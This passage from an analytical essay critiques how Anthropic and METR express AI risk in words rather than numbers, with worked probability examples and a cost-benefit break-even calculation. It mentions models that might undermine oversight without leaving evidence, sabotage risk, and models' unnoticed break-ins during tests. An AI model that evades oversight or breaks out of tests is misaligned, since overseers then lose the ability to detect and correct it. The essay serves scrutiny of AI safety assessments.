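Anthropic then rates the terms in words. For instance, it rates broad, unknown misalignment as "very unlikely" and says the catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. One reader might take these phrases to mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of misalignment and a 70% success rate for the safeguards, which leaves a 0.03% chance of misalignment with unmitigated harm. Another might take them to mean 5% and 55%, which leaves 2.25%. Both readings are reasonable, but their results differ by a factor of 75, even before anyone estimates the size of the harm.

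The terms also depend on one another. Much of the argument relies on the claim that the models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without leaving evidence, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic acknowledges many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance the models can undermine oversight this way. If they can't, the chance of dangerous misalignment is 0.1% and safeguards miss 10% of the harm. If they can, the chance is 10% and safeguards miss 90%. Multiplying the average chance by the average share missed gives 0.08%. Multiplying within each case and then taking the weighted average gives 0.46%, more than five times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the models can undermine oversight.

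Mowshowitz calls the decomposition an accounting identity, which is true by definition but not obviously useful when nobody can measure the terms. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour as reliably as it assumes, since it had overlooked its own models' break-ins until it reviewed old tests. He does agree with Anthropic's decision to rate the risk "low", rather than the "very low" that its claims together implied, to allow for greater uncertainty. This adjustment is like adding the chance that the argument is flawed, but without putting a number on it.

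Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the change from "very low" to "low" also reflected recent cybersecurity incidents. Because neither rating has a number, a reader can't tell whether Anthropic thinks the risk has doubled or grown a hundredfold.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk from the company's models in summer 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". Karnofsky, who had argued for shrinking rough estimates, was a co-author. An internal team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, endorsed the rating but questioned some of the argument for it.

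METR was more critical of the February 2026 report's section on automated research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the "very low" rating relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if the other 15 employees all said no, that would rule out only a "yes" share above about 18% among similar staff, and colleagues who share the same information aren't independent observers. METR added that the argument had missed the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

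METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted "very low" because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026) that METR had questioned a risk report's method while again affirming that the risk is low.

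A company has some reason to describe a risk in words rather than numbers. A figure such as 0.03% would suggest more precision than the evidence supports, and newspapers would probably print it without its interval. But the February report also concludes that Anthropic's work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", and its executive summary gives no figure for the costs or the benefits. Anthropic could make that claim easier to check by publishing a break-even probability instead of a forecast. Suppose it believed that society gains $50 billion a year from its work that it would not otherwise get. At $10 million per life, the work would fail the test if it caused more than 5,000 expected deaths a year. For a catastrophe that kills 100 million people, that is an annual chance of one in 20,000. Critics could then dispute the $50 billion or argue that the "low" risk is higher than one in 20,000.
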